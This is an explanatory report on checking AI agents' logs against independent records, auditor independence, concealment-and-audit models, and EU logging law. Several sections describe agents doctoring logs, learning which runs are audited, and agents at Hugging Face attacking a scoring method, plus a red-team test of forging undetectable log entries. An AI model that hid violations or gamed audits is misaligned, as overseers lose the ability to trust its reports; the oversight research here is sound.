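Even the figures in the second column are too high, because they include tool output that the harness saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted evidence came from material that the harness hadn't written. An auditor who uses a model to read logs, as the investigators at OpenAI did, shouldn't rely on the model's assessment of how strong its evidence is.

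Giving the models the ledger as well barely changed how often they named the fault. The ledger's value came from mechanically comparing it with the log.

### Comparing the two accounts

Comparing the log with the ledger reveals messages missing from the log and text that the harness invented or rewrote, which appears only in the log. Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of rules to split it into comparable pieces, and some need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error notice.

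| Runs | Timing of the rules | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, five harnesses | Developed on these logs | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | Some exemptions added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 37, 4 or 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Fixed before the first run | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, other two harnesses | Fixed before the first run | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

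The DeepSeek row has three false-alarm counts because the researchers changed the exemptions after seeing the logs. The comparison flagged 37 honest logs with only the exemptions they had named beforehand. Most of these alarms came from a run's last tool result, which never reaches the relay. Exempting such results in more formats helped cut the count to 4, and a correction for aider cut it to 1. These changes look sensible, but exempting whatever caused the false alarms would lower the count whether or not the exemptions were justified.

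The GPT-5.5 runs are much better evidence, because the researchers committed their predictions and rules to the project's repository before the first run. On the first three harnesses, the comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It reported no invented or rewritten text in the 84 unaltered logs. It correctly reported missing messages in 15 of those logs, where SWE-agent had dropped the calls.

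Rules that accepted every log would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered logs with the ledger from a run on a different task, and the comparison flagged all 199.

The result for the last two harnesses depends on a corrected reading of opencode's exported database. The preregistered scoring script couldn't read the database properly and found only 3 of opencode's 8 omissions. The corrected reading found all 8, which raises the total from 47 to 52.

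The 140 logs produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − *p*)<sup>140</sup>, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 2.1%. At a rate of 2.1%, a company with 10,000 runs a day would face about 200 false alarms a day. The runs also share fourteen tasks, so they provide less evidence than 140 unrelated runs would.

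Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The rules always caught newly written text, but the model found one weakness in them. The researchers repaired it, and the repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in a second round. However, they also flagged 2 of 21 honest cline logs that the original rules had passed. Testing with one attacking model over two rounds is a useful start, but it can't rule out other weaknesses.

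### The same harness with a different model

For most operators, accidental gaps are probably a more common concern than deliberate lies. SWE-agent's logs were less reliable with some models than with others, although the harness was the same. Misleading gaps or entries appeared in 4 of its 28 unaltered logs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs.

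The flaw was the same each time, but some models trigger it more often because they send more replies with several tool calls, which SWE-agent rejects. A firm that had checked its logs carefully could therefore lose entries after switching models, even if the harness stayed the same. A short comparison with a second record would reveal the loss, but a checkpoint or signature would not.

### Short runs and an honest operator

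No run in these experiments lasted more than seven minutes, and all the tasks were software repairs. None involved a negotiation, a payment or another organisation. A purchasing agent might work for days, switch between models and receive messages from people whose software the ledger doesn't cover.

The relay was also the harnesses' only route to outside systems in the main GPT-5.5 test, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Firm A couldn't isolate a purchasing agent as completely, because the agent has to contact suppliers and a bank.

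The researchers ran the system themselves and assumed that its operator was honest. An operator who controlled the ledger could rewrite it to match a false log. The model provider's copies of 708 calls offer a partial check on this. Running the comparison from those copies gave the same findings on all 84 runs, so an outside copy can replace the ledger's record of model traffic, at least where the provider keeps everything. No run had a dishonest operator, so the result doesn't test what one would do.

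The ledger records only part of what the relay misses. For the last tool result of a run, it holds an exit code, which can show that a program failed but not whether a supplier confirmed forty laptops or fifty.

In the hardest test, a harness put a false result in the log and showed the model the same false result. This result appeared in 11 of 14 runs. Exit codes still exposed all 11, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

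The added time and storage don't seem to be a serious obstacle. The relay added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, and the researchers calculate that more efficient storage could reduce this to 1.08 times.

A log that isn't flagged has passed a narrower test than the one for Zhao's "supported". It matches what the ledger recorded, but the ledger didn't record everything, and the agent may have broken a policy through actions the ledger recorded. If the purchasing agent ordered forty laptops without a grant and logged the order accurately, Dai and colleagues' comparison would not flag the log. An auditor using Zhao's method would need the authorisation server's log to find the violation.

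### A trial on working agents

Zhao's method is untested, but the paper proposes an experiment in which researchers would start with complete records and known violations, then delete fields or whole records, sometimes re-signing the shortened log so its seal stayed valid. They would count correct verdicts, correct reports of "undecidable" and false accusations, and time each check. The experiment would show whether auditors can apply the method, but not how often real logs are incomplete.

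Testing what a record written by one party can prove would take a field trial. Several firms could run ordinary purchasing and email agents for a few months while an outside party kept a ledger. Banks and mail providers would supply their own records of the payments and messages. Before the first run, the researchers would fix the claims to be tested and the rules for comparing the records. A separate team with the operator's full administrative powers would secretly plant omissions, false entries and actions that bypassed the harness.

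The first thing to measure would be how many consequential actions honest logs omit. If they omit almost none across different harnesses and models, a custodian would be enough for most routine purposes, because the main remaining danger would be later edits. If they often omit payments or orders, operators would need a second record even when nobody suspects them of cheating.

The planted actions would show how much protection each second record gives against a dishonest operator. An outside ledger might catch most false entries but miss an order sent from another machine, though a bank or supplier might still have recorded it. Planted actions that appeared in nobody's records would give a minimum estimate of what these methods miss even when combined.

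The trial would also need many more honest logs than the laboratory tests had. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 independent honest logs with no false alarms. A large firm could produce that many in a day, but the sample should cover many kinds of task, since 3,000 nearly identical purchases would be little evidence of the false-alarm rate for unusual ones.

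## Who chooses, pays and checks the observer

A field trial of agents' records would mean little if the firms being tested could choose a ledger-keeper who overlooked their faults. Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers record accurately. In practice, their accuracy depends partly on who hires them, an effect economists have studied in other industries.

A watchdog is captured when it starts to serve the party it watches, which can happen without a bribe. Suppose firm A chooses its custodian, pays it an annual fee and also rents cloud storage from it. If firm A asks the custodian to accept a batch of late records without comment, the custodian knows it might lose firm A's business by refusing. Emirdag requires a custodian to be independent of the operator and to have no financial interest in what the agent does, but a company that depends on operators' fees could argue that it meets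 both conditions.

| Outsider | Who usually chooses and pays it | Other business with the operator | What the operator can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | The operator | Cloud storage or software | Future fees |
| Observer at a bank or model provider | The operator, as a customer | Payments or model calls, which are the main business | The whole account |
| Investigator | The host invites it, and sometimes pays | Consulting or a sales partnership | Access, data and computing power |

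Capture does the most damage where nobody can check the outsider's work. If a custodian signs two conflicting receipts, firm B can show both to an arbitrator, but there is no such proof when an investigator describes a deception as a misunderstanding. Investigators may also need the host's help to do their work. Those at OpenAI, for example, needed its help with computing power.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

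The most useful evidence on hiring and paying auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the plant hired and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certification. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

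The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
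- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

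Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower six months after the last audits, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit.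 Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

The researchers tested the four parts only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a plant and, more tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300.

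Gujarat later adopted some of the reforms tested in the study. The regulator cited the findings in its revised audit scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work.

### From chimneys to agent logs

The payment rules would be fairly easy to apply to AI agents. An insurer could collect a fee from every firm that runs purchasing agents, pay auditors a flat rate from the pool, and assign auditors to firms by lottery. A firm then couldn't replace an auditor who asked awkward questions, and an auditor would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency.

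Assigning auditors by lottery requires auditors who can replace one another. In the first year of the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and testing waste water is much the same job everywhere. Many accounting firms could learn to check purchase logs, but few organisations can assess an unreleased AI model. An evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where an auditor first has to learn a client's business.

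Backchecks are harder to do for agents, because nobody can resample last month's negotiation the way the colleges could resample the same pipe. A second auditor could reread firm A's log, which would expose a careless or dishonest first auditor. But if the harness had left firm B's revised offer out of the log, both auditors would miss it. Backchecks of agents therefore need a second record of the same events, in addition to a second auditor.

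Planting faults to test an auditor would be easier with agents than with factories. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theoretical paper by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes what a monitor is supposed to measure, to see whether the monitor reports the change. Testing a pollution inspector this way would be unacceptable because it would mean releasing extra waste into a river. But with firm A's consent, an insurer could have a purchasing agent place a harmless order above its spending limit, then see whether the auditor reported it.

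Auditors of AI agents also lack the numerical legal limits that pollution auditors can check readings against. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether an agent negotiated carelessly, so their disagreement would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false pollution reading. A bonus for accuracy would work best for plain facts, such as whether an order had a valid grant.

### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

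Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, offers more than a decade of experience with checking custodians. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which let a browser verify that it has reached the real website, such as that of the user's bank.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but didn't disclose it. The public found out at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning. DigiNotar had previously passed an outside audit. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the servers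 the intruder broke into, and that someone had tampered with the logs.

Google engineers responded by designing public, append-only logs built on Merkle trees. They work as follows:

1. A certificate authority submits a new certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't come with enough of these promises.
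4. Monitors read the logs and alert a website's owner to any certificate the owner didn't request.
5. Auditors, which here are mostly programs, check that each log has kept its promises and shows everyone the same history.

Certificate authorities had little choice about joining, even without a law, because few websites would buy a certificate that the main browsers rejected. Chrome began requiring the promises for one class of certificate in 2015. It extended the requirement to all new Symantec certificates in June 2016, after Symantec issued 187 certificates without the website owners' knowledge, and to every authority's new certificates in April 2018. Apple made a similar rule, and Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025.

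The browser makers also decide which logs to accept, whereas firm A chooses its own custodian. This difference is important, but some conflicts of interest remain. DigiCert and Let's Encrypt issue certificates and also run logs, and Google runs logs and makes the most widely used browser. Until 2022, Chrome required one promise from a Google log. It now requires promises from at least two different log operators, so no company can vouch for a certificate alone.

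Several logs have failed:

- In 2016 Google's own Aviator log missed its 24-hour deadline for adding certificates, and Google closed it to new entries.
- In 2020 an intruder exploited a flaw in server-management software and gained access to the signing key of a DigiCert log called CT2. DigiCert reported this, and browsers stopped trusting new promises from the log.
- In 2021 a single bit flipped in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably through a hardware fault. The entries no longer matched the fingerprint that the log had signed, and nobody could repair it without breaking the hash function. The log had to stop accepting certificates.

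None of these failures seems to have been deliberate fraud by the log's operator. Outsiders could detect the Aviator and Yeti failures from public data, and the browser makers enforced the rules even against Google. Websites could keep working because each certificate had promises from more than one log. An agent's operator could similarly deposit its checkpoints with two custodians at little extra cost.

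### Why certificates are easier to watch

A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing the certificate reveals little unless the site is meant for internal use. Publishing Firm A's log would reveal rival suppliers' prices. Certificates also follow one format, which a program can check without judgement, and a typical website needs only a few a year, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one run.

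Certificate logs are also read by people with a reason to check them. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot a false one immediately. But if firm A published its log in encrypted form, a stranger couldn't tell that the order for forty laptops should have been for fifty.

The most important difference is that an agent's email or web request usually works whether or not anyone has logged it. A fraudster can't do much with a secret certificate, because a fake website has to show it to a browser, which checks for the promises. The closest equivalent to the browser is a gateway such as a bank, which could refuse to process a payment without a custodian's receipt. If a few large payment networks required receipts, operators would probably comply as quickly as the certificate authorities did. But the requirement would cover little besides payments, and banks have less to gain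 than Google did, since the false certificate had targeted Google's own users.

### Audits of an agent that can conceal

The Gujarat plants knew when an auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but they couldn't rewrite the auditor's notes, as some AI agents can. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and how much effort to put into hiding the violation. The company that provides the agent decides how often to audit it and writes the penalty for a violation into the agent's training objective.

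In simplified notation, let *g* be the agent's gain from the violation, *a* the chance of an audit and *S* the penalty. Concealment effort *c* costs the agent *k*(*c*) and leaves a chance *d*(*c*) that an audit will detect the violation. The violation is then worth

*g* − *k*(*c*) − *a* · *d*(*c*) · *S*

and complying is worth zero. The agent complies if no level of concealment makes the violation worth more than that, which requires

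*a* ≥ the largest value, over all *c*, of (*g* − *k*(*c*)) / (*d*(*c*) · *S*)

Suppose, for example, that a purchasing agent gains 10 points by taking a forbidden shortcut and loses 100 if an audit detects it. If the agent hides nothing, an audit detects the shortcut 90% of the time. If it doctors its log, it loses 4 points, but the chance of detection falls to 20%.

| Runs audited | Value of violating openly | Value of violating and hiding it | Agent's choice | Chance of catching it |
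|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 5 | Violates openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | Violates and hides it | 2% |
| 20% | −8 | 2 | Violates and hides it | 4% |
| 35% | −21.5 | −1 | Complies | Nothing to catch |

Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% more than halves the chance of catching the agent, because hiding becomes worth the effort. A company that judged its agents by how many violations it caught would think its agents had improved. Gans and Holden also show that harm to other people can rise, for instance if an agent hides its violations by working through someone else's systems.

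More auditing eventually deters this agent, and so does a larger penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing slightly more than 3% of runs is enough. Penalties for people and firms can't grow without limit, because they can go bankrupt or refuse the job. An agent's provider can set the number as high as it likes. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can then deter every type of agent in their model, on three conditions:

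- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't learn before it acts whether an audit is coming.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

If the agent can give up 8 points to erase all the evidence, the violation always gains it 2 points, whatever the penalty or audit rate *a*. If it can instead give up 2 points to find out which runs the company will audit, it can take the shortcut only in the others. Its average gain is then (1 − *a*) × 10 − 2, which stays positive until the company audits 80% of runs. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because the agent never takes the shortcut in an audited run.

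Independent custodians and observers could supply the first two conditions. A custodian keeps the evidence where the agent can't reach it, and could also run the lottery that decides which runs to audit. If it held the lottery after firm A had deposited the logs, using a random number published later that day, neither firm A nor its agent could know in advance which runs would be chosen. Evaluators already hide some of their tests from the companies they assess. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

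Protecting the evidence may not have been enough at Hugging Face. Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the agents' main violation survived the known attempts to alter it. They blame the other two conditions. For many of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a legitimate solution. Stopping earned nothing, and the agents expected at worst to lose credit for the task, so a forbidden attempt was never worse than giving up. OpenAI had also fixed the scoring method in advance, so the agents could gain by investigating it. Giving some credit for stopping would have reduced the incentive to break the rules, even with the same logs and audits.

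*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) also models the incident, treating the agents as a large population, and reaches a compatible conclusion. It finds danger only when the agents believe an audit is coming, can reach the record the audit will use, and think detection is unlikely. Removing any one of these conditions makes the population safe, although an evaluation that nobody expects to check anything is useless. The model leaves out learning, but the paper notes that agents who watched others attack for days without consequences would come to think detection less likely. Deterrence would therefore need occasional, visible detections.

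Both results are theoretical, and Gans and Holden's is in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gans and Holden assume that the agent knows the odds of an audit and weighs the penalty exactly as written. They acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how a real agent ranks its options, and that an agent may give up nothing by hiding violations if it uses the provider's computers to do it. They also assume that the provider wants to catch violations. An operator that wants to hide its agent's misconduct poses a different problem, closer to that of the Gujarat plants. Fines on such an operator are also limited by what it can pay.

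### Who pays Accenture and METR

Embedded evaluators currently get their positions by agreement with the companies they examine. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

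Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a multiyear partnership, agreed in 2025, to deploy AI at other companies and train 30,000 people on Anthropic's Claude models. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. The company had projected that its work with AI partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double in a year. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if its evaluation fee was guaranteed.

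On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter with minimum terms for embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times, the letter says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture's arrangement appears not to meet the term on other business. It is less clear whether it meets the term on payment, because a fixed fee doesn't depend on the findings but a decision to renew the contract might.

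METR comes closer to the letter's terms. In September, Anthropic was discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are difficult to avoid in a small field. MINT Research notes that Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026, previously led policy research at OpenAI. Former employees may know best where to look, so banning them would make audits worse. It seems more sensible to publish the ties and have someone without them check a sample of the work.

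METR's own funding also doesn't guarantee it access. Its investigators at OpenAI worked unpaid and still worried that a harsh report would discourage future invitations. An evaluator with its own funding but no right of access depends on the host in much the same way as one the host pays.

Having several evaluators would help if the company couldn't keep only the most agreeable one. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, that Anthropic expects AI companies to use several evaluators at once, and that Accenture will work for other developers. The arrangement would look more like the Gujarat reform if a pooled fund paid all the evaluators and a body outside the companies assigned them.

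### A trial that separates the reforms

Gans and Holden's prediction would be the cheapest to test because researchers could use a sealed test environment. They would give agents tasks with a tempting shortcut, and vary the audit rate, the penalty in training and whether the agents could edit their logs. If agents concealed more as audits increased, but not when another party held the logs, the case for outside custodians would be much stronger. If agents ignored the stated audit rate, Gans and Holden's model would be a poor guide to setting audit rates.

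A larger trial could find out which of the Gujarat reforms matter. An insurer might recruit several hundred firms that use purchasing agents, and researchers would randomly vary three things:

- whether the firm or a lottery chooses the auditor
- whether the firm or a pooled fund pays
- whether a second auditor rechecks a fifth of the work

These combine to make eight groups. With the firms' consent, the researchers would plant a known fault in each set of records, then count how many faults the auditors reported and how many false accusations they made. If auditors miss 30% of the faults under ordinary arrangements, the researchers would need about 240 independent audits to have an 80% chance of detecting a reform that halves that rate. The same audits can test all three reforms, because each reform applies to half of them. Finding out whether one reform works only in combination with another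 would take roughly four times as many audits, or nearly 1,000.

If backchecks alone eliminated most missed faults, firm A could keep choosing and paying its auditor, and firm B would only need to ask who did the rechecking. If auditors chosen by the firms still missed more faults than other auditors despite the backchecks, regulators and insurers would have good reason to stop operators from choosing their own auditors.

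There are too few leading AI developers for a trial like this. Anthropic could instead give Accenture and METR the same internal records, with the same planted faults, and have them report separately to a third party. The two reports might differ because of skill rather than commercial ties, so the researchers would want to repeat the exercise at a developer that does no other business with Accenture, which rules out OpenAI.

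## What laws and standards require of agent logs

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit outside evaluators, and firm A can choose whether to deposit its logs with a custodian. A law could remove that choice. The EU's AI Act already requires logs, but Zhao argues that this isn't enough, because the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them.

### Agents that the AI Act covers

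The Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as deciding whether a person gets a loan, screening job applicants and pricing life or health insurance. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include those for medical devices and lifts.

Buying laptops is on neither list, so the Act wouldn't require firm A to log its order. A bank whose agent decides personal loan applications would have to keep logs. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a product's release, so these rules generally don't apply to an agent that misbehaves in a developer's internal tests.

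*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. The code helps determine which bodies may assess an agent, but doesn't make the agent high-risk.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is a firm that uses the system. The deployer is usually the agent's operator. Three articles each set out part of the logging requirements.

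| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 doesn't list the events. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

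- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

A bank would still have to work out whether its loan agent's log needs the applicant's income, the model's full reply or the name of the employee who approved the decision. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act for engineers, likewise finds no specific guidance on what data to record.

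The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a set of compliance notes that the company marks as unfinished, presents a nearly identical list as the minimum for every high-risk system. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes a log format, incorrectly says that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards.

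Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. A bank that deleted its logs after six months could have nothing left to examine if a rejected applicant complained in the seventh. Storage should rarely be an obstacle to keeping logs longer. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year, and recommends keeping high-risk records for twelve months.

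### Outsiders may read the log but needn't write it

None of the three articles requires an outsider to write or hold a record, or requires hashes, signatures or checkpoints. Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-resistant, although Emirdag describes it as being about "tamper-resistant logging". Article 15 requires protection against interference by unauthorised third parties, but a bank that edits its own log isn't a third party.

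Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to give a competent authority access to logs under its control if the authority makes a reasoned request. The 2026 amendments also let the European Commission's AI Office order inspections of companies it supervises directly, such as those that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

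These powers strengthen the case for leaving logs with the operator, because they make it much riskier to falsify a log for a regulator. But a fine deters lying only if someone might discover the lie. If a log looks complete but omits one loan decision, the regulator, like Zhao's auditor, can't tell that anything is missing. The applicant may have kept a rejection letter, which would be a second record of the decision, but these articles don't require anyone to compare it with the log.

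### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess AI systems.

Many systems will have longer. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A private bank that launched a loan agent in November 2027 could therefore run it without these duties until it significantly changed the design. Operators often replace an agent's model, so it matters whether that would count as a significant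 change.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main group of Annex I products. The Commission must instead write safety requirements for AI in machinery that reflect several parts of the Act, including its rules on logs. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Older rules for banks and brokers

Some agents already fall under record-keeping rules that predate them. Emirdag lists several in finance but cautions that the list is illustrative and isn't legal advice. US brokers must keep various records for three or six years under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, and EU investment firms must keep records for five years. The payment-card industry's security standard, which companies accept by contract, requires audit trails of activity in payment systems. In November 2025 Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover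 agents.

The American rule once came fairly close to requiring an outside custodian. Until 2023, a broker that kept its records electronically had to name an outside party that had access to them and promised to supply them to regulators. This access made it harder for a broker to withhold records, though the outside party never had to write them or check that they were complete. A broker can now name one of its own senior executives instead of an outside party.

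### Standards still in draft

The Act specifies little about the content of logs, so that content depends largely on technical standards. Zhao recorded the status of the main documents in September 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft, at the ballot stage since 28 August |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, as part of a European framework for trustworthy AI | Under approval |
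| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft, July |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | Initial public draft, August |
| AIMS | Identity and permissions of agents | First working-group draft at the IETF |

A ballot on a final ISO draft normally lasts eight weeks, so this one should have closed in late October. If it passed, the standard could be published by the end of December or soon after.

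The European standard matters most for the AI Act. If the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but most would probably choose the method that regulators already accept. Requiring providers to deposit checkpoints with an outside party would therefore have much more effect in that standard than in a voluntary ISO document.

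Neither NIST draft specifies what a firm's agents should log. AI 300-1 leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step such as the confirmation box in firm A's chat window. Zhao suggested to NIST that the template should include a question about what decides whether a model's proposed action takes effect. AI 200-2 covers how to evaluate a system, but a good evaluation before release doesn't show what an agent did afterwards.

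### What an Internet-Draft is worth

An Internet-Draft is not binding on its own. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. A "MUST" in a draft applies only to software that claims to follow the draft. A regulator or customer could make a draft's contents compulsory by writing them into a rule or contract.

Most proposals for agent records are individual drafts, which represent only their authors' views. A working-group draft has somewhat more weight because a group of IETF participants has agreed to develop it, though it may still change completely or never become a standard. AIMS is a working-group draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), an individual draft that three of the AIMS authors published in February 2026, applied existing identity standards to agents instead of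 inventing new protocols.

| Draft | Who writes the record | Who holds it | Whether omissions show | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | The operator | An independent custodian | A gap in the numbers reveals a lost record, but not an action that nobody recorded | Individual |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Each participant, including outside services | An audit store, which another party may run | Yes, if another participant recorded the action | Individual |
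| Sharif | The agent | The operator, preferably with a fingerprint stored elsewhere | A broken link reveals a lost record, but not an action that nobody recorded | Individual |
| Stone | The agent's software | Whoever receives the exported bundle | A broken link reveals a lost record, but not an action that nobody recorded | Individual |
| AIMS | Each deployment decides | Each deployment decides | Only if the deployment adds a second record | Working group |

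Among these, only Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design has the service at the other end routinely write its own record. In May 2026, they proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT to develop the design. The group would produce an architecture, common data formats, extensions to existing protocols and advice on using them, but it wouldn't write auditing policies or compliance rules.

In one response, Sweeney (2026), who develops software for delegating credentials to agents, pointed out that shopping agents often use ordinary retail websites. These sites recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a small file that keeps the customer logged in. They have no authorisation server and may not detect that an agent is involved. Sweeney wanted the group to define a receipt that works without such a server, because otherwise the standard would serve companies such as firm A and its bank much better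 than a person whose agent buys shoes.

AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven fields, including the action the agent requested. But according to Zhao, the fields don't include the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. In the laptop dispute, firm A could therefore meet the minimum by recording that its agent had placed an order with firm B, without recording whether the order was for forty laptops or fifty. Guidance from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, recommends logging such details.

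### Keeping records coherent across organisations

Even if every firm kept a good log, someone would have to make sure the logs were compatible. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability and traceable identity among ten principles. They conclude that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that no single actor can ensure an agent is reliable, secure and trustworthy.

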